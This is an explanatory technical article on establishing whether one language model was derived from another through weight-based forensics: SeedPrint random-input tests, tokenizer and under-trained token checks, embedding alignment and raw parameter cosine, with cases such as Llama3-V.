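# Detecting whether one AI model descends from another by comparing their weights

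## What it means for one model to descend from another

A neural network consists of a fixed layout of arithmetic operations and a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights. Training one from scratch starts with random weights and takes a great deal of text and computing, so many developers instead start from weights that someone else has published and train those further. The new model then descends from the old one. Publishers often don't state which model theirs descends from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, list no parent.

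Comparing weights is a way to establish a model's ancestry when the record is missing. An examiner compares a base model, whose weights another model may have started from, with a suspect model, whose ancestry is in doubt, to determine whether one inherited from the other or both inherited from a common ancestor. The answer can affect licences and reputations. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) frames the question as whether a model was derived from an existing one or trained independently from scratch. The paper was the basis for an allegation, which Huawei denied, that Huawei's Pangu model derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The methods are passive because the examiner looks for traces left by ordinary training, whereas a watermark is planted by the owner before release. Most of the methods require access to the weights.

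### Which relations count as descent

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, call a model derived if it inherits a substantial portion of another model's learned parameters. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use a symmetric definition in which two models are related if they share a common weight ancestor. This definition includes siblings. Their lineage score is also the same whichever model comes first, so identifying the parent requires release dates or other records.

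| Relation | How the model comes about | Weight descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same weights, sometimes stored at lower precision ("quantized") | Yes |
| Fine-tune | Further training on a narrower task, on instructions or on human preferences | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Further training on a large body of general text | Yes |
| Merge | A weighted sum of several models' weights | Yes, partly from each |
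| Pruned model | Removal of layers or units, usually followed by more training | Yes |
| Upcycled model | Copying an ordinary model's layers into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each piece of text | Yes |
| Siblings | Two separate trainings of one base model | Both from the base, neither from the other |
| Same series | One developer's recipe at several sizes | No, if each size has its own random start |
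| Distilled student | Training a new model to imitate another's outputs | No, if the student has its own random start |
| Independent | Separately drawn starting weights | No |

Whether one model descends from another depends only on its history, however far its weights have moved since. Llemma, a mathematics model, is a fine-tune of a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2. It is still a descendant of Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of extra training, which is 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

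Descent can also be partial. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has some layers from Mistral-7B and others from elsewhere, so an examiner has to test the descent of such a model layer by layer. Merges are partial in another way, because they combine the weights of several parents, which usually have a parent in common. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that fine-tunes of one base combine well, partly because pretraining has already settled the arrangement of their neurons, while models from different random starts are hard to connect even when they learn the same task.

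A model's name is a poor guide to its descent. Llama 2 7B shares its architecture and developer with the first Llama 7B, but the two are independent. The chat model Vicuna descends from Llama 2 in version 1.5 but not in version 1.1. Conversely, models that look like just the small members of a series can be descendants of an earlier model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) relates Meta's account that the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 came from pruning Llama 3.1 and then distilling.

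"Distilled" is the most misleading label, because a distilled model learns from one model's outputs but may start from another's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the starting point of every "distilled" R1 model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for instance, is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after two or three passes over 800,000 training examples, so its weights descend from Qwen and not from R1, whatever it learned from R1's answers. The same ambiguity appears in the research. Shao and colleagues label the distilled models in their benchmark as derivatives, and a method that compares only weights identifies them perfectly. That would be very hard to explain if the distilled models had started from fresh weights, so they presumably started, like the R1 models, from the weights of the model they are said to derive from.

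### Why the null hypothesis concerns starting weights

A statistical test needs a null hypothesis, which here means a precise definition of "unrelated." *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats the starting weights as the only relevant source of randomness. It describes training as a function A that turns starting weights into final weights. A includes everything else: the data, their order, every design decision, and even the random choices made during training. If two developers draw their starting weights independently, the final weights A₁(start₁) and A₂(start₂) are also independent, because fixed functions of independent quantities are independent. This is true even if both developers train on identical data. A definition that required different data would be of little use, because most language models learn from much the same web text.

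A distilled student's training depends on its teacher, but only through the teacher's outputs. Renumbering the teacher's internal units would not change those outputs, so the student would come out the same. The student therefore cannot inherit the teacher's numbering, and a test that looks for a shared numbering remains valid. For the purposes of such a test, a student that starts from its own random weights is independent of its teacher, even if it imitates the teacher perfectly.

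Experiments support this, though only at limited scale. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo design on the same dataset, using different starting weights and data order, and their tests found no dependence between the two at any of four checkpoints. The last checkpoint came after 18 billion tokens, which is early in training by current standards. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also kept the data order the same, and models from different seeds (the numbers that fix the random draw) still had distinct fingerprints. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored near zero against their teachers, though the largest of these models had only about 30 million parameters.

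Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, count two models that start from the same random weights as related, even if their training had nothing else in common. Under Shao and colleagues' definition, neither would derive from the other, since neither received learned parameters from the other. Two teams that ran the same public code with the same default seed could in principle produce such a pair. This is unlikely between rival developers of large models, whose code and layer sizes usually differ, but anyone alleging copying should rule it out.

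Similar behaviour and shared weights can each occur without the other. Zhang and Goldstein call similar behaviour homogeneity and shared weights homology. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, yet when Zhu and colleagues compared next-token predictions, it differed from Llama 2 more than two independently trained models did. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models by the first token of their answers, found that an Nvidia model with documented Llama 3.3 ancestry answered more like Alibaba's Qwen models than like any Llama model.

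### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts with a token embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector of d numbers, with d often in the thousands. The model looks up the row for each token of its input and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in the 7B Llama models. Each component of a block adds its result to the vector, turning x into x + f(x). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every block works on the same d coordinates, so any renumbering of them has to be the same throughout the model.

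A block has two main components. One of them, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, Q, K and V, to produce the token's query, key and value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value reaches the first. An output matrix O then maps the result back to the d coordinates. Most models split this work among several parallel "heads". Many also use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *AWM* that this rotation reduces the ways Q and K can change without altering the attention pattern.

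The other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each token separately. A plain MLP has two matrices. The up projection U expands the d numbers to h hidden units, a simple nonlinear function σ acts on each unit, and the down projection D returns the result to d numbers:

plain MLP(x) = D σ(Ux)

A gated MLP has a third matrix G, the gate, and multiplies two sets of hidden values entry by entry (⊙):

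gated MLP(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced several versions of the gated form into transformers. One of them, SwiGLU, is now standard, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. In a gated MLP, one hidden unit consists of a row of G, the same row of U and the matching column of D. Moving all three to the same new position leaves the output unchanged.

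Normalization steps keep the vectors at a steady size. The usual kind, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. There are few gains, so an examiner can compare all of them with very little compute. Most of the weights are in the seven matrices Q, K, V, O, U, D and G of each block. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) represents a model by these matrices.

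### Measures of similarity and error

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), and 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (1, 2) and (2, −1). To compare two weight matrices, one writes each out as a single long vector. Unrelated random vectors of n entries, centred on zero, typically have a similarity within a few multiples of 1/√n of zero, and 1/√n is about 0.001 for half a million entries. In one clear-cut case, Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between a quantized copy of Mistral-7B and its original, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

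Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two sequences after subtracting each one's mean, so it measures whether they rise and fall together. The sequences (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and a Pearson correlation of −1. Chen and colleagues use Pearson correlation on sequences with one number per layer.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (3, 0) has singular values 3 and 2, and neither swapping its rows nor applying a rotation changes them. This is useful when someone may have rearranged a model's weights, but singular values discard detail that could tell two models apart. Chen and colleagues found that the leading singular values of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B fall off in closely matching curves, although they classify the two models as belonging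 to the same series rather than sharing a base model.

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The p-value is not the probability that the models are independent. If an examiner reshuffles one model's hidden units 99 times and the original order matches the other model better than all 99 shuffles do, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles. Zhu and colleagues tested 210 pairs, 141 of them independent. A cut-off of 0.01 would flag one or two of those 141 by chance, on average.

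Many methods produce a score without a p-value, and researchers judge these by how well the score separates related pairs from unrelated ones when the ancestry is known. AUROC (also written AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so random scores would give 0.5 on average. If two related pairs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unrelated pairs score 0.5 and 0.1, the related pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, and the AUROC is 0.75.

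An accusation of copying calls for a stricter measure than AUROC. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is the share of related pairs a method detects when its threshold is set so that only 1 in 100 unrelated pairs passes. A method can score well on AUROC but much worse on this measure. REEF, which compares models' internal activations, has an AUROC of 0.896 in Shao and colleagues' benchmark, but its true positive rate at 1% false positives is only 0.634, so it misses more than a third of real descendants.

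Both figures also depend on which pairs are tested. On the 150 pairs that Zeng and colleagues assembled, REEF's AUROC drops to 0.778, while their own method correctly classifies all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. Even with no errors on 90 unrelated pairs, the method's actual false positive rate could still be about 3%, or higher if the same few models appear in many pairs.

In Shao and colleagues' tests, descent is much harder to detect without access to the weights. The two methods that use weights alone reach AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.995. Of the four methods that use only a model's answers, the best reaches 0.712, and none detects more than 36% of descendants at a 1% false positive rate.

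## Why random starting weights stay visible after training

A derived model's weights stay close to those of its base model, and this similarity is usually strong and easy to measure. Every trained model also keeps much fainter traces of its random starting weights, which help explain why two models trained separately on the same data end up with different weights.

### How far training moves a model from its base

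A weight matrix W the size of an attention matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. By the 1/√n rule for random vectors centred on zero, the cosine similarity between W and an unrelated matrix of the same size is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/4096, or about 0.00024.

Now suppose that further training adds a change Δ to W, and that Δ is r times as long as W when both are written out as vectors. With so many entries, a change that has nothing to do with the existing weights is almost exactly at right angles to them. By Pythagoras, the new matrix has length |W|√(1 + r²), while its dot product with W is still |W|². Therefore

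cos(W, W + Δ) = |W|² / (|W| · |W|√(1 + r²)) = 1/√(1 + r²)

A change one tenth the size of W (r = 0.1) leaves a cosine of 0.995 with the original. A change twice the size of W leaves 0.447, still about 1,800 standard deviations above the value expected for unrelated matrices. A derived model can therefore learn a great deal and remain recognizable.

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine over all weights at once between Llama 2 7B and each of five descendants. Vicuna 1.5, trained on 370 million more tokens, scores 0.9985. Code Llama, trained on 500 billion more, scores 0.686, which by the formula means a change about as large as the base. The number of extra tokens only roughly predicts how far the weights move. A finance model trained on 5 million extra tokens moved further (0.9979) than the medical model Meditron did with 48 billion (1.0000).

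Unrelated models can score well above zero on this measure. In the same paper, small models with different random starts have cosines of 0.30 to 0.33. This is probably because the RMSNorm gains usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they point the same way in every model. A 12-layer Llama-style model with d = 768 has only 19,200 gains, but at their starting values they add as much to the whole vector's squared length as 48 million weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. Comparing the large matrices one at a time avoids the problem.

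### What weight decay leaves of the starting values

Many developers train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks every weight slightly at each step before adding an update based on the data. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the shrinking factor is 1 − ηλ. After T steps, the direct contribution of the starting weights W₀ is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ W₀ ≈ e^(−ηλT) W₀

With a learning rate η of 3·10⁻⁴, a weight decay λ of 0.1 and T = 500,000 steps, ηλT is 15, and e⁻¹⁵ is about 3·10⁻⁷. A starting value of 0.02 then contributes about 6·10⁻⁹ to the final weight, far less than the rounding error in the 16-bit formats common for published weights. Learning rates usually fall during training, in which case the sum of the rates over all steps replaces ηT. If the average rate is half the peak, the fraction of the starting value that remains is e^(−7.5), or about 0.0006.

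Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, use the same product, decay times summed learning rate, as one measure of how fast training removes the influence of the starting weights. They multiplied the starting weights of small image classifiers by different factors and measured how much the final test accuracy varied. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points, and training for 5,000 epochs barely reduced this. With Adam, which had no weight decay in their setup, it varied by only 4.3 points, so traces of the start can be removed without weight decay. However, these experiments changed only the overall scale of the starting weights, and a network can lose every trace of that scale while keeping an arrangement that its starting weights determined.

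The starting values themselves survive in networks whose weights barely move. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (2020) describes marking the starting weights with a letter-shaped mask, training the network, and then looking for the letter. The letter was still visible in networks that trained stably, but faded in mid-sized networks whose training was unstable. The decay calculation suggests that no such mark would survive a long AdamW run.

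### Which unit took which role

The division of labour among hidden units can outlast their starting weights. Before training, the units of an MLP differ only in their random weights. One unit happens to respond slightly more strongly than the others to some pattern in the text, so training adjusts that unit more for the pattern and strengthens its response. Updates from the data then rebuild the unit's weights as fast as weight decay shrinks them, so the unit keeps its role even after its starting values have disappeared.

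If someone renumbers the hidden units in the starting weights and then trains on the same data in the same order, the final model is the same except that its units are renumbered in the same way. The order of the units' roles in the finished model therefore comes from the starting weights, not the data. Each block of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has nearly 40,000 digits. Two independent runs will not arrive at the same order by chance, even if they learn much the same features. A fine-tune starts with its base model's order and is unlikely to change it.

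Two models that share only their random starting weights probably resemble each other less than two that share a trained base. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny disturbances early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity falls quickly as training continues. Two runs from one seed can therefore separate before each unit's role has settled. A derived model starts from weights well past that stage.

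### Token preferences before training

SeedPrint tests whether models share a random start by comparing their responses to meaningless input. It requires access to the models' internals, because it feeds in random vectors and reads the final hidden layer. The idea came from a bias in untrained transformers, which *Transformers Are Born Biased* examines in detail. When given random text, an untrained model predicts a few tokens much more often than the rest, even though it has learned nothing about language. In an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one seed made token 23062 the top prediction for 6.35% of random sequences of 1,024 tokens, while another seed made token 20694 the top prediction for 10.2%. The two models had identical embeddings, so the difference came from the random weights in between.

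This happens because the model's internal vectors contract toward a similar direction. To score a candidate token, the model takes the dot product of its final vector with that token's row in an output matrix. In an untrained model, these rows are random and of similar length, so one token can repeatedly score highest only if different inputs produce final vectors that point in similar directions. This was the case in a small GPT-2-style model, where the average cosine between the final vectors of unrelated random sequences was 0.46. It was 0.25 in a version with only MLPs and about zero in a version with only attention.

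MLPs start the contraction because common activation functions treat positive and negative inputs differently. The simplest case is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let u be a hidden unit's input, random with mean 0 and variance σ². The average of ReLU(u) is σ/√(2π), and the average of its square is σ²/2. For two unrelated inputs, the expected cosine between the vectors of hidden values is therefore

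(σ²/2π) / (σ²/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

A second such layer raises this to 0.49, and it approaches 1 as the network deepens. A symmetric function such as tanh keeps it at 0.

Attention then amplifies the shared direction that the MLPs introduce. With random weights, attention roughly averages the vectors in a sequence, so the part they share survives while the rest cancels out. The random weights alone determine the direction of that shared part. After one ReLU layer and one averaging step over T positions, the expected cosine between two sequences is T/(T + π − 1), or 0.98 for T = 128. In real transformers, the residual stream dampens the effect.

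The effect is much weaker in the Llama design that most current models resemble. In a small untrained Llama-style model, the most frequently predicted token was the top prediction for only 6 to 9 of 10,000 random sequences, against an expected 0.3 for any given token, and it usually changed with sequence length. The gated MLP probably explains this. It multiplies the gate's output by a second random projection that is as often negative as positive, so a unit's average over random inputs is close to zero and the ReLU argument no longer applies. SeedPrint therefore has to detect a much weaker bias in these models than in the GPT-2 examples.

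### How SeedPrint tests for a shared seed

The test compares two models without needing either one's starting weights:

1. Feed both models the same random sequences. Tong and colleagues draw random vectors in place of token embeddings, so that no input can match memorized text.
2. Average each coordinate of the output over all the inputs. The output can be the token scores or, more reliably, the final hidden layer.
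3. In each model, pick the m coordinates with the most extreme averages, and keep those that both models have in common. The original version uses the lowest averages, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* the highest.
4. For each remaining coordinate, compute Kendall's τ between the two models. This is the share of input pairs that both models rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.
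5. Compare these τ values with those from two matrices of independent random noise, and call the models related if the p-value is below 0.01.

Tong and colleagues found a tiny average correlation, about 0.006, between a trained model and the same model before training. If this is Kendall's τ, the two put about 50.3% of input pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. With 10,000 inputs, a single τ varies by about 0.0067 by chance, so one coordinate isn't enough to detect the signal. Averaging over 50 coordinates would reduce that variation to about 0.0009 and make the signal clear, if the coordinates' errors were independent.

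That condition is doubtful because the coordinates of a real model's output tend to rise and fall together, while those of the noise matrices do not. This can make the p-values too small. *Transformers Are Born Biased* checks the noise model against about 2,500 pairs of untrained models and finds correlations centred on zero, as expected. It does not run a comparable check on trained models, which are the ones an examiner would compare.

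### What the experiments found

The main experiment used small Llama-style and Qwen-style models with four random seeds, all trained on the same roughly 10 billion tokens of web text in the same order. The test linked every trained model to its own starting weights, with p-values between 6·10⁻⁴ and 10⁻²⁴ for the hidden layer. It never linked a trained model to the starting weights from a different seed. But three of those eight mismatched pairs had p-values below 0.05, where chance would give fewer than one on average. This could mean that the test's p-values run too low, but eight pairs are too few to be sure.

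These runs were also short. *Transformers Are Born Biased* lists training settings for a separate experiment on a similar model: a weight decay of 0.1, a learning rate that falls from 6·10⁻⁴ to 6·10⁻⁵, and about 262,000 tokens per step. If the seed experiments used similar settings, more than a quarter of each starting value would have survived 10 billion tokens. The test could then have been detecting these remnants rather than a lasting arrangement of roles. The conference version, *SeedPrints* (Tong and colleagues, 2026), reports that the test still works after large-scale pretraining, which would answer this objection.

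A second experiment continued training a seed-1000 model on two very different collections, TinyStories (synthetic children's stories) and The Stack (computer code). For comparison, it did the same with a seed-123 model that had also learned from the original web text. The table compares each resulting model with the seed-1000 model before the continued training. The p-values come from the hidden layer.

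| Design and new data | p-value, true descendant | p-value, other seed | Weight cosine, true descendant | Weight cosine, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style, TinyStories | 8·10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.332 |
| Llama-style, The Stack | 3·10⁻⁶⁹ | 0.83 | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| Qwen-style, TinyStories | 5·10⁻⁷¹ | 0.065 | 0.999 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-style, The Stack | 2·10⁻⁷⁶ | 0.49 | 0.995 | 0.328 |

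SeedPrint gets all eight comparisons right, and training on the same text does not make the unrelated model look like a relative. Tong and colleagues conclude that earlier methods all fail on code. For the weight cosine, this conclusion depends on a fixed threshold of 0.8. The Llama-style descendant scores 0.585, below the threshold but far above the unrelated model's 0.301, and in the Qwen-style runs the cosine passes the threshold easily. The activation-based REEF does worse, scoring the unrelated Llama-style model slightly above the true descendant. The continuations mainly confirm that a derived model stays close to its trained base, and provide little evidence of how long the random start itself remains visible.

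The same is true of the tests on published models, since they compare against the finished Llama 2 7B, not its starting weights. The p-values for its descendants are below 10⁻⁴⁰ after up to 1.8 billion tokens of further training, 5·10⁻⁴ for Meditron after 48 billion, and 0.002 for Code Llama after 500 billion. Code Llama's p-value is below the 0.01 cut-off, but it is modest evidence if the p-values do tend to be too low. Its weight cosine of 0.686 is arguably more convincing, even though it is below the 0.8 threshold. On the benchmark of Shao and colleagues, SeedPrint reaches an AUROC of 0.992, about the same as the two methods that use weights alone.

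### Replication

No independent team appears to have replicated or disputed the seed test. *Transformers Are Born Biased* shares most of its authors with the original paper and reports many of the same results. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, cite SeedPrint but do not rerun it. Their own method compares the tokens that models favour on 250 factual prompts, where training data has a much stronger influence. Models with the same training data but no shared weights scored 0.48, while fine-tunes and their bases scored 0.39. Responses to meaningful text can make independent models look related, which is a good reason to probe with random input.

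The closest outside support comes from *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), which trained models on identical data and varied either the starting weights or the data order. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart by the text they generated. Differences due to data order faded as training went on, in runs of up to a trillion tokens. This does not replicate SeedPrint, because telling two models apart is easier than linking a trained model to its seed. A replication could use the 45 training runs of the Pythia language models released by van der Wal and colleagues (2025), which cover nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and include about 7,000 intermediate checkpoints.

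## First checks on tokenizer, embeddings and raw weights

An examiner can compare two models' files before running either model. The quickest checks take seconds but rarely establish whether one model descends from the other. Comparing the weights directly takes a little longer, and is often enough to answer that question when both models have the same layout.

### File hashes, configuration and shapes

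A cryptographic hash is a short string that depends on every byte of a file. If two weight files have the same hash, they are for all practical purposes the same file, and one model is a copy of the other. The copy may be a permitted re-upload, which is common for openly licensed models. A mismatch means very little because, as Thakur and Khoury point out, any change to the weights changes the hash. So does saving the same weights at another precision or splitting them across a different number of files. Hashing each tensor (one named array of weights, such as a block's Q matrix) separately is more useful, because fine-tuning leaves the tensors in any frozen layers identical.

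The configuration file gives the number of blocks, the width d and similar settings. The common safetensors format puts a list of tensor names and shapes at the start of each weight file, so Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can read the full layout from a few kilobytes. A match shows that two models share a design, but not that one descends from the other, because developers freely copy published designs. Thakur and Khoury list seven independently trained models that match Llama 2 7B in having 32 blocks, a width of 4,096 and 11,008 hidden units.

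Different shapes don't rule out descent either. SOLAR-10.7B was made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports no match for SOLAR, along with a note that the layer counts differ.

### Tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a model reads. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token. Tens of thousands of these merges produce a vocabulary and an ordered list of merge rules. Both depend closely on the sample. For example, *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several Swiss German tokens in the StarCoder2 tokenizer to a single source file containing solutions to a word game.

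Two developers who train tokenizers on different text will not produce the same list of tokens. An identical list shows that one copied the other's tokenizer or that both copied a third, but this is weak evidence that the models share weights, because tokenizers are openly reused. GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, although all three models are independent. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer. Qwen and Llama 3 both extend a tokenizer that OpenAI published, so the roughly 100,000 tokens they share are not evidence of shared weights. Tokens that one developer added later are more informative, because unrelated models are less likely to contain them.

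A changed tokenizer doesn't rule out descent. Rakuten 7B descends from Mistral 7B, but its developers enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens to handle Japanese. A developer can also replace the vocabulary entirely. The method in *Fast Vocabulary Transfer for Language Model Compression* (2024) trains a new tokenizer on specialized text and keeps the existing model. Each new token's embedding starts as the average of the old embeddings for the pieces the old tokenizer would have split it into.

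### The Llama3-V case

Added tokens helped expose Llama3-V, an image and text model released in 2024 by a team that included two Stanford students. Users noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. Both models build on Llama 3, so much of their tokenizer and design would match anyway. But TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Llama3-V's tokenizer also included the special symbols that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. The code was nearly the same, with some variables renamed, and Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the configuration file also matched.

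Copying MiniCPM's code and tokenizer without its weights could explain all of this. The tokenizer gave investigators a reason to look closer, but much stronger evidence came from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient texts that the MiniCPM team had scanned and annotated character by character. Liu Zhiyuan, a member of that team, told Sun (2024) that the data had never been public, yet Llama3-V could read the slips and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Llama3-V could in principle have learned those mistakes from MiniCPM's answers, but only if its developers had images of similar characters to ask about. Two of the developers, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologized for failing to do full due diligence, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024).

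### Comparing embeddings

If two models have the same vocabulary, an examiner can compare their embedding matrices row by row. A row in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, so the cosine between unrelated random rows has a standard deviation of about 0.016. High cosines across thousands of rows show that one model inherited the other's embeddings or that both inherited them from a third. They don't show that the other layers have the same origin, because a developer can start with another model's embeddings and random weights everywhere else. The input embeddings make up only about 2% of Llama 2 7B's parameters.

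When the vocabularies differ, the comparison has to use the tokens both models share. The examiner matches these by text because the same token usually has a different number in each vocabulary. Tokenizers also mark a leading space with different characters, so the examiner has to make these characters uniform first. The result is two matrices, X and Y, with one row per shared token in the same order.

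If a derived model keeps its base model's coordinates, the cosine between X and Y is already high. If someone has reordered the coordinates, the columns of X no longer correspond to those of Y. In AWM, Zeng and colleagues restore the correspondence in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every column of X and every column of Y.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of columns with the largest total absolute cosine, using a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm.
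3. Flip the sign of any column whose cosine with its partner is negative.

A more flexible approach is to fit a rotation R that brings XR as close as possible to Y. The best rotation (allowing reflections) is R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. But a rotation of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million free parameters, so some of the resulting agreement is spurious. For two matrices of random numbers with 32,000 shared tokens, fitting a rotation raises the expected cosine from 0 to about 0.3, while matching columns raises it only to about 0.02.

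Fitting the rotation on half of the shared tokens and measuring the cosine on the other half removes this bias. The cosine can still be well above zero for independent models, because those trained on similar text learn similar relations between words. A match that appears only after a rotation is therefore much weaker evidence of descent than one that appears in the original coordinates.

### Rarely trained tokens

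Some tokens in a vocabulary almost never occur in the training text. As *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) explains, a token's embedding row gets no gradient unless the token appears in the current batch. A row that never gets a gradient stays at its random starting value if training applies no weight decay, but Land and Bartolo expect weight decay to shrink it toward zero. In OLMo, they found that the rows for untrained tokens stayed at their starting values in the first version, which applied no weight decay, and were close to zero in version 1.7, which did apply it.

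A shrinking row can still be useful because weight decay multiplies every entry by the same factor, which leaves the row's direction unchanged. In the earlier AdamW example, the starting values shrank to about 6·10⁻⁹, but the row of a token that never appeared has no updates to outweigh them. Of the two common 16-bit formats, float16 would round these values to zero, while bfloat16 can store far smaller numbers and would keep the direction. In principle, an examiner could therefore compare two models' random starting values directly, although a single appearance of the token late in training could overwrite them.

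This only works for input embeddings. Every training step adjusts every row of the output matrix, which scores candidate tokens. Land and Bartolo expect the output rows of all untrained tokens to move in a similar direction, away from the model's average output vector, so hundreds of matching output rows may provide little more evidence than one. Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use the same matrix for input and output, so their input rows move in the same way. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, describes a related asymmetry in one of its models, which could understand the name Ma Jiaqi but not write it. The given name is a single token that rarely occurs in ordinary text.

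Rare tokens are also useful because fine-tuning data seldom contains them, so a derived model's rows for these tokens should stay close to those of its base model even when other rows have moved. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of AWM, relies on this. It tokenizes a large body of text, discards every token that doesn't appear, and keeps the rarest of the rest. Discarding the absent tokens removes any that a later developer added, but it also removes the tokens whose rows are most likely to retain their starting values. HuRef then combines the chosen rows with other weight matrices instead of comparing them directly. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses 4,096 tokens in its own runs of HuRef's method. No published lineage test appears to rely on untrained rows alone.

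The number of under-trained tokens varies widely between models. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. They confirmed 20 such tokens in Llama 2 7B, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B.

The repetition test also works on models whose weights are private. A leaked early version suggested that Mistral's "medium" model might derive from Llama 2 70B. Land and Bartolo found that "medium" failed to repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, whereas Mistral's "large" model failed on strings typical of Mistral's own smaller models. The result for "medium" is consistent with descent from Llama 2, but an independent model with the same tokenizer could fail on many of the same strings. GPT-NeoX 20B, Pythia 6.7B and OLMo, which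 were trained separately, all have trouble with the fragment "FFIRMED", which is in the tokenizer that OLMo took from GPT-NeoX. The full list of failures is more informative than any one token because the list also depends on the training data. For example, the same test found 178 under-trained tokens in OLMo and only 10 in GPT-NeoX.

### Raw weight cosine

The most direct check is the cosine similarity between all the weights of one model and all the weights of the other. HuRef (Zeng et al.) calls this parameter cosine similarity, or PCS, and reports values above 0.995 between the first LLaMA-7B and each of ten descendants. Four independent models of the same size scored below 0.016. The table gives some of these values and others from later work.

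| Pair | Relation | Raw cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Nous-Hermes | Derived | 0.9998 | Bin Adil and Aamir |
| LLaMA-7B, Alpaca | Derived | 0.9991 | Zeng and colleagues (HuRef) |
| LLaMA-7B, Chinese-Alpaca | Derived | 0.9952 | Zeng and colleagues (HuRef) |
| LLaMA-7B, InternLM | Independent | 0.0028 | Zeng and colleagues (HuRef) |
| LLaMA-7B, OpenLLaMA | Independent | 0.0116 | Zeng and colleagues (HuRef) |
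| LLaMA-7B, Llama 2 7B | Independent | 0.0151 | Zeng and colleagues (HuRef) |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenLLaMA | Independent | 0.089 | Thakur and Khoury |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Independent | 0.158 | Thakur and Khoury |

The independent pairs have small scores, but they are far higher than chance would produce. For vectors of 6.7 billion entries, the 1/√n rule gives a standard deviation of about 0.00001, so even InternLM's 0.0028 is more than 200 standard deviations above zero. The RMSNorm gains probably cause the high cosines between small unrelated models, and they might also explain these scores if the calculation includes them. At their starting values, the 266,240 gains of a 7B Llama would alone produce a cosine of about 0.09. Training changes the gains, so this is only a rough guide.

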